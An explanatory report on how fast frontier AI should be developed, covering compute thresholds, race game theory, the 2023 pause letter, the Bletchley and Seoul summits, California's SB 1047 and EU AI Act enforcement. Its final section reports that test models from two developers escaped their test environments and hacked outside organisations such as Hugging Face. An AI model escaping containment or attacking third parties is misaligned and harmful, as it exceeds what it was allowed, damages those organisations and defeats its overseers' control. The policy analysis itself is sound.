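# How fast should advanced AI be developed? The positions of governments, religious leaders and civil society, and how each would be enforced

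## What it means to set a pace for AI, and the means of doing so

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Since 2023, governments, religious leaders and campaign groups have argued over how fast those companies should go. Some want no restraint, others want a halt or a ban on building anything beyond a certain point, and a third group between them wants the work to continue at a controlled rate. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, took the middle position. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI said they agreed, though it was less clear what they had agreed to. "Nobody has given a substantive explanation of what 'slowdown' means," the industry critic Ed Zitron complained in MyJoyOnline's *Questions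 mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like*.

### Frontier models and what makes them better

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached at the time, so the boundary moves every few months. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led jointly by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for size or computing power. This keeps the definition current but gives inspectors nothing to measure, which is one reason lawmakers have used computing power when they wanted a clear threshold.

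Developers first pre-train a model on vast amounts of text, images and sound so that it learns general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026). Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary of that report, attributes progress to more computing power ("compute"), better algorithms, and larger and cleaner datasets.

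AI systems now also contribute to the research. When they do a growing share of the work that produces their successors, people in the field call this recursive self-improvement. As one sign of it, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce research results on a standard test about 20% of the time, and that fifteen months later they had saturated the test. Amodei thinks AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason.

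Public measurements do not clearly support his claim. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As of September 2026, the best score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. That is more than twice the rate for models without step-by-step reasoning (6 points), but the rate has not recently increased. The models that companies use only internally may be further along. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In spring 2026 it could say only that this length was at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, because its tasks do not reliably measure anything longer.

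All of this concerns development, or how quickly capability rises. Adoption, or how quickly people and firms put AI to use, can move at a different speed. A hospital can go on introducing existing models for years after the last new one. The safety researcher Daniel Eth, quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks many supporters of a slowdown want exactly that. They would like better chatbots, medicine and science, but no superintelligence in 2027. The two speeds also affect each other. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra restates Arvind Narayanan's idea that a self-driving car or a booking agent has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from the failure, and people may not volunteer as test subjects. If he is right, slow adoption already slows development to some extent, without any law.

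### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of these inputs to count. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) in a training run, and a rule of thumb estimates it from two numbers:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations to make the prediction and roughly four more to calculate how to correct the error. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's threshold of 10²⁶. The same model would need about 42 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold.

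A developer knows N and D before the run starts, and so knows whether a rule will apply, whereas nobody knows a model's capabilities that early. An outsider can also estimate the total computation from the hardware. For example, 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 52 days to complete the run in the example above. Suppliers' records and electricity bills could help an outsider identify a site of that size.

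The measure is weak because it leaves out two sources of ability. Reasoning systems, which work through a problem in explicit steps, gain much of their ability from extra computation at the time of use, which the formula does not count. The second source is distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases in which researchers needed only about 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, since it needs a teacher, but it spreads frontier capabilities to developers who never come near a compute threshold.

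### The range of positions

Five positions cover most of the ground:

- Speed first: build as fast as possible, because the benefits are large or because a rival will otherwise get there first.
- Development under rules: go at any speed, but test, report and secure the models.
- Paced development: continue, but take each step in capability only after meeting stated safety conditions or waiting out a fixed period.
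- Pause: stop training or developing models above a stated level, with a date or condition for starting again.
- Prohibition: ban such models with no end date, or until demanding conditions hold, such as scientific consensus and public consent.

Definitions of pacing differ on whether it includes a pause. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training." He means that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm it. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the word more broadly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level comes into existence in a given territory. Under that definition, a pause is one form of pacing, though the crudest.

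The group describes four ways to set a pace. A government could make companies spend all their compute on serving customers, which would stop frontier training. It could require, say, 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the companies must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. It could allow companies to use a model for AI research only nine months or so after its training ended. Or it could cap the danger, for example at a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. The group concedes that 1% is enormous, since US aviation rules tolerate a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It still prefers a risk cap in principle, because a cap rewards a company for being safe and not merely for being slow. But nobody can measure existential risk the way an auditor can count compute, and the companies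 would put heavy pressure on whoever estimated it.

People who want AI development to stop completely consider any milder limit inadequate. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After Anthropic first quantified its own restraint, as a 14-day wait before a new frontier model works on its successors, Häggström (2026) raised the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

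Researchers and campaigners use "superintelligence" for AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, which nobody claims to have built. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", usually as two words, for AI in general. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 therefore concerns the companies' present systems as well as any future ones, and signing it does not show whether a signatory would ban superintelligence in the campaigners' sense.

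### Who can detect a breach, and who can punish it

A limit on the pace of AI development holds only if someone can detect when a developer breaks it and penalize that developer. The available means differ a good deal in how well they allow detection and punishment.

| Means | Who can detect a breach | Who can punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The company, its staff, and any evaluator it lets in | Customers, investors and recruits, by going elsewhere |
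| Moral appeal | Anyone, but only from public conduct | Nobody by force; followers, voters and employees can withdraw support |
| Reporting duty | A regulator that compares reports with incidents; whistleblowers | A regulator or court, for a false or missing report and not for speed as such |
| Fine | A regulator with access to records; auditors | A regulator or court |
| Licence | The licensing authority, before training or release | The same authority, by refusing or withdrawing the licence |
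| Control of chips and power supply | Chip makers, cloud providers, customs officers, grid operators | Governments, by cutting off supply |
| Criminal penalty | Investigators, usually with help from insiders | Courts, against individuals as well as firms |
| Treaty | Other states, through inspectors or intelligence services | Other states, through sanctions or by resuming the race |

Detecting violations is generally the harder part of enforcement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about how companies build and test their most advanced models, and least about the models that are never released. The World Internet Conference reviewed the arrangements of 24 countries as of 31 August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably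 stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A country with these weaknesses may have a ministry, a statute and a large maximum fine, and still not learn that a company has broken the rule.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access to a company's models, staff and records, like the supervisors who work inside some banks. They would make broken pledges much easier to detect but would not punish them, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can presumably remove them. To punish broken pledges, Amodei relies on reputation. When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls such effects very strong but offers no figures, and he grants in the same passage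 that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

Treaties are hard to enforce because no court has authority over the parties. One expert argued in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that slowing the AI race could prove harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

### The race problem

Even a developer who would prefer a slower pace has a reason not to slow down alone. Suppose two players, A and B, which may be companies or countries, each choose to pace or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

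| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma over AI development, two parties, A and B, each choose whether to race or pace. If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both paced.

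If a racer faces an expected penalty E, the chance of detection multiplied by the sanction, racing alone yields 4 − E. Once E exceeds 1, this is less than the 3 from mutual pacing, so mutual pacing is stable because neither side gains by breaking away. Mutual racing is also stable until E exceeds 2, when its payoff of 2 − E falls below the 0 from pacing alone. Pacing is then the best choice whatever the other side does. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the sanction must exceed 4 for E to exceed 1, and 8 for E to exceed 2. Severe sanctions can make up for poor detection, and the AI Futures Project relies on this when it suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might suffice if the penalties were harsh. For pacing to be the best choice in every case, the penalty must also fall on both sides when both race. A treaty whose sanctions lapse as soon as the other party cheats can keep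 mutual pacing stable but cannot end a race already under way.

Suppose instead that racing alone is dangerous, because the winner may lose control of what it has built, and that the payoff for racing alone is only 2.5. A now prefers to pace if B paces, even with no penalty for racing, so trust is enough. The trust must be fairly strong, though, because A gets 0 if it paces and B races. A gains by pacing only if it thinks B is more than 80% likely to pace.

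Much of the disagreement between the speed-first camp and its critics is over which of these two games matches reality. President Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins," which describes the game with the payoff of 4. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that payoff. They argue that racing sacrifices safety, may bring a smaller prize than expected, and makes the opponent more likely to race too. But a government that accepts the danger may still race if it thinks a rival's victory would be just as bad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of officials who would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

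Formal work on the subject began by modelling that attitude to rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, that choose a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. "Enmity" *e* measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams, with μ still at 1, reduces the chance to zero.

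Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the risk rises from 50% to 67% if both teams in the example know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Taken at face value, this is an argument against the transparency that nearly every pacing proposal depends on.

A newer model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), reverses the finding. Its two firms can watch each other and adjust their speed continuously, whereas the teams in the 2013 model chose only once. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone, is for both to race. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both is not. In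 between, both patterns can be equilibria. In one numerical case from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once. That difference is enough to deter a firm that looks only at profit. The model leaves out whatever harm a disaster does to everyone else, and firms that took this into account would pace more readily.

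Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm sees its rival's newest capabilities only after a fixed delay. In much of the middle range, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a lead before its rival can respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that racing tends to lead to secrecy. A race already in progress therefore lengthens the delay, which makes pacing harder to start.

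Laboratory evidence is consistent with this, though it comes from a stylised game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

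## The first call for a pause and the first government thresholds, 2023 to 2024

The first public attempt to make all the leading developers slow down together came in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to start immediately, include all the key developers, and be public and verifiable. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Work on making existing models safer and more reliable could continue.

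During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm. The institute conceded within days that this would take longer than six months. The letter had called for a pause of "at least" six months and set no condition for ending it, so a strict reading of "beyond a reasonable doubt" could have stretched it to years.

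More than 1,800 people had signed by the end of March and more than 30,000 by September. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute.

### Why no laboratory paused

Nobody had agreed what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, as Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested training compute as a proxy, with a pause that could apply to runs above some threshold, but proposed no number. The institute could hardly have derived one from GPT-4, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute the model used. In the spring of 2023, rivals therefore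 had no reliable way to tell whether their next training run would count as more powerful than GPT-4. Epoch AI later estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The letter also did not name anyone to verify a pause. On 13 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at MIT that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). In May he told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start within six months. In *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, observed that GPT-5 was essentially the only thing the signatories had asked anyone to pause, and that it did seem to be on pause. He guessed that preliminary tests had disappointed OpenAI. With no one to verify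 this, the public could not tell whether OpenAI had stopped for safety or because it had run short of ideas, and had only Altman's word that it had stopped at all.

Altman said that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", though Business Insider also quoted him as agreeing with parts of its thrust. He pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between training and release. He added that the company's current work on top of GPT-4 raised safety issues that the letter left out entirely. OpenAI was then adding plugins that let the model take actions for a user, and a limit on training new models would not have covered them.

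The letter also carried no sanction. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*, reported an interview in which Sundar Pichai was asked why he did not email his engineers and tell them to stop. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he replied, and he saw no effective way to pause without governments. The laboratories faced a prisoner's dilemma in which the expected penalty for defecting was zero. The institute hoped that trust would be enough, because it believed that the laboratories wanted a pause and that a joint public commitment would relieve competitive pressure. Pichai evidently lacked that trust, and Musk's announcement in July of his own AI company, xAI, cannot have encouraged it.

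The institute responded to the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for the pause, because six months is also very little time to write safety protocols and get the whole industry to adopt them.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later said that he had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that his main aim was to make it respectable to ask whether AI should go "full steam ahead". He may have said this with hindsight, but Pichai had also taken the letter as a conversation starter in the week it appeared. The letter did well by that measure, as Senate hearings and White House meetings followed. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, thought that the signatories had gained attention but lost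 credibility among the people who build AI. He accused them of "virtue signaling" in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023).

### Present harms and future dangers

Some of the most hostile replies came from researchers whose work the institute had cited in support. Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, which appears in the letter's first footnote. In a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, they argued that the harm from AI was already happening and came from companies, not from imagined "powerful digital minds". They pointed to exploited workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and would hold them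 accountable for what their products produce.

They also objected to framing the debate around speed. They wrote that AI development is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". Slower development could still leave the same firms deciding what to build and who profits from it. This objection applies to every later proposal on pace as much as to the letter.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a more practical case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. A pause on training new models would have left that tool running. Kapoor and Narayanan also thought containment, which might work for nuclear weapons, was poorly suited to AI, because a compressed model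 roughly as capable as GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred to regulate applications through product safety and consumer protection. They were right that nobody could recall models that already ran on laptops, but the letter concerned the next and largest training runs, which only a handful of companies could afford.

The institute replied that people could be concerned about both present and future harms, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. Bengio conceded more to the critics. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that damage to people alive today was much more tangible than long-term risk, and that he did not share many of the views associated with "longtermism", which gives great weight to the far future. He signed because companies had begun to compete harder after ChatGPT and because laws take time, though he had only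 a "slim" hope that the letter itself would slow the companies down. The letter and the DAIR statement also both supported laws to mark synthetic media and make companies answerable for their systems.

It is hard to establish whether the letter drew attention away from present harms, as critics charged. AI Now Institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, made the charge most plainly in *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, saying that hypothetical risks distracted from enforcement needed "in the here and now". Six months later Axios found the public conversation intensely focused on the social, political and economic risks of generative AI, which suggests that present harms were still getting attention. But the British government was by then preparing a summit "aimed specifically at frontier AI", which is closer to what the critics had feared.

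The letter also drew the opposite objection, that it did not go nearly far enough. Aaronson noted in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky held this view and had called in *Time* magazine for a complete shutdown of AI scaling. Yudkowsky believed that researchers did not yet know how to control what they were building, so a six-month pause meant little to him.

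### From Bletchley to Seoul

By September 2023 the organisers had largely shifted their appeals from companies to governments. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) asked for registration of large accumulations of computing power and for licences to deploy powerful systems. "The steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now," said Anthony Aguirre, its executive director. He now spoke of "slowing down" instead of a six-month pause, and cited China's approval process for chatbots as proof that a government could delay releases. Tegmark wanted an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, so that companies would have to show a system was safe before releasing it.

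The British summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The declaration contains almost nothing on the pace of development. It mentions AI's "rapid and uncertain rate of change" only as a reason to study the dangers urgently, recommends a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, and sets no limits or sanctions. Its main value was probably that the United States and China endorsed the same description of the problem.

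A smaller group at Bletchley discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. China was not in the group. Four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The institute had no legal power to require it.

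On 30 October, two days before the summit, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which set the United States' first compute threshold for AI models. Anyone developing a model with more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, had to tell the federal government about planned and current training, security measures, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. A cluster running at that rate would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, so this second threshold helped the government find sites where a reportable training run could take place.

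The order addressed two of the letter's weaknesses. It set a numerical threshold, which Epoch AI estimated at about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, and it specified who would receive companies' reports. But a company could still train as large a model as it liked, as quickly as it liked, provided it told the government. The order gave officials no power to refuse or delay a training run. The underlying statute's maximum penalty for wilfully withholding information was a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine was trivial for a company spending $100 million on a model, though the prison term was perhaps a stronger deterrent.

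That statute was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and collect information about its capacity. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that Biden had exceeded his powers because earlier presidents had used the act for shortages of physical goods, not as a general power to regulate a technology. The order's defenders could reply that it only demanded information, which the act allows the government to collect. The courts never settled the point. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

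The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, dealt more directly with pace. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the pledges in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how it would keep the risks below those thresholds. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. This was a conditional pause that each company would trigger for itself, based on a model's risks rather than on the date and comparison with GPT-4 used in the 2023 letter.

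The Seoul commitments limited the pace of development on paper, but each company chose its own thresholds, judged whether its safeguards were good enough, and could rewrite its policy later, as some did. No outside body could order a company to stop. Testing promises made at Bletchley six months earlier had already been broken, which gave little reason for confidence.

Governments at Seoul took a first step towards replacing these private thresholds with common ones. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. But they agreed only to work on proposals, and the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without any shared thresholds.

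### California's SB 1047

While governments met in Seoul, California's legislature was considering a bill that would have made similar promises compulsory. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, along with some costly modifications of such models. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model.

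The bill set no limit on the speed of development, and a developer with good safeguards could have moved as fast as before. But it would have made the last clause of the Seoul commitments law, at least for deployment. It also had better means of detecting violations than anything governments had tried until then. Developers would have had to hire independent auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and the bill would have protected employees who reported dangers.

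The attorney general could have sought fines for violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and later violations up to 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and then $30 million. A company expecting billions in revenue might have accepted such a fine as a business cost. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order the company to stop. Such an order, or a claim for damages, would have been harder to ignore.

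OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules belonged in federal law and that a state law would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. After Wiener accepted several amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill. Both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

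Newsom accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, and so would apply strict standards to a large system even when it performed basic tasks.

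The first objection had some force. Two and a half weeks earlier, OpenAI had released o1-preview, a reasoning model of a kind that is more capable than a training threshold would suggest. But the existence of dangerous small models is a reason to regulate them in addition to the largest ones, which Wiener said the veto left without binding rules. Newsom's point about settings applies better to harms such as those from a biased hiring tool than to the harms covered by the bill. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous wherever people can access it, and by the time a regulator has identified the high-risk use, it may be too late to withhold the model. Newsom promised to work with the legislature on a replacement, and a year later he signed a narrower law built mainly on disclosure.

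## Laws that bind developers without fixing a speed: the EU and US states, 2024 to 2026

Newsom's replacement law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's broader AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and began to bind developers of general-purpose models a year later. New York and Illinois have since passed laws too. All these laws require developers to assess dangers, write down how they will address them and report what goes wrong, but none sets a speed for development. Whether they can still slow a frontier developer depends on a few clauses about testing, releasing and withdrawing models, and on whether anyone uses those clauses.

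### From a compute threshold to a fine

Most of the AI Act regulates uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, and puts the heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models regardless of how people use them. Under Article 51 in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and is then classed as a model with systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 already exceeded that threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends.

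The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, such as a distilled one, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It must update the threshold as the technology changes, and says the figure is "currently under review". A higher figure would free some smaller or older models from the duties but would hardly affect the leading laboratories, whose models are far above it.

*Article 55*, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, sets out the duties. Developers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must also protect the model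 and its hardware against attack. The Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, so it has to convince the Commission by other means. The code comes closer to regulating pace than the Act does, because signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Each company still writes its own criteria for "acceptable", as it did under the Seoul commitments, but a regulator can now demand to see the reasoning and evidence.

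The Commission has had the power to make such demands since 2 August 2026. *Article 91* lets it require documents and information. If these prove insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code and the option of using outside experts. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This is close to what Amodei wants from embedded evaluators, except that the company cannot dismiss the evaluators. Their access also ends with the particular evaluation, whereas an embedded evaluator would stay.

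Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the developer to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a systemic risk must rest on an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request to restrict or withdraw a model only has to meet the general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Ignoring a request is a ground for a fine. If the developer offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding.

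*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. With T for that turnover:

maximum fine = max(0.03 × T, €15 million)

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, this comes to 0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion. The €15 million floor matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For all others, the maximum equals about eleven days' turnover. Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, the maximum is a smaller share of current turnover for a fast-growing company, such as 1.5% if turnover has doubled.

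A fine also requires intent or negligence, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. If the company in the example sees a one in four chance of being caught and fined the maximum, its expected penalty is €300 million. A company that expects to gain more than that by reaching the market first has a financial reason to take the risk. The chance of losing the European market altogether may deter it more than the fine.

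The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster. Under Article 5(3), it can order interim measures in urgent cases before opening formal proceedings, based on a prima facie finding of an infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. Among the laws compared here, this is the clearest power to delay a release. However, it applies only to release in the EU, so a company could continue training and selling the model in the United States. A company might also challenge the clause in court. The Commission based the regulation on two articles of the Act that let it set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, and a judge would have to decide whether those arrangements can include an emergency ban or whether the ban is a new power that the Act doesn't grant.

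### What the Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, delayed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems. Developers and users of such systems in fields such as hiring, education and credit now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the deadline moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed to comply were not ready. The package also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026.

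Enforcement against general-purpose models was still set to begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus therefore makes it easier for European firms to adopt AI but gives OpenAI or Google no extra time to meet their duties as developers. The delay hurt people whom an automated system wrongly rejects for a job or a loan more than it hurt campaigners for slower development of frontier AI.

### Models that are still in testing

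The first serious problem for these rules came from models that companies were only testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incidents did not involve selling anything to those organisations, and it was unclear whether the AI Act applied.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A Chinese legal analysis, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), combines this exclusion with the definitions of a "provider", who places a model on the market, and of placing on the market, which means supplying the model in the EU for the first time. On that reading, a laboratory that has not released a model has no duties for it under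 the chapter, however dangerous the model is. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, made a similar point in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). He called the Act "product legislation" and saw no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release.

The Commission told Soares that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 gives this some support, since it mentions risks from development, which would make little sense if development were wholly exempt. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a narrower reading. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they become applicable if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The two statements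 are hard to reconcile, because a company can breach duties that begin with pre-training without any escape, whereas if the duties begin only with an escape, the Act cannot require the precautions that would have prevented it.

One possible solution is for the European Commission to hold a company responsible, once it releases a model, for how it handled risks throughout the model's development. A company that tests a model it already sells could not rely on the exemption. The Commission's *General FAQ* also extends the idea of placing on the market to models used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A model that helps run a chatbot service might therefore fall under the Act without being offered for sale.

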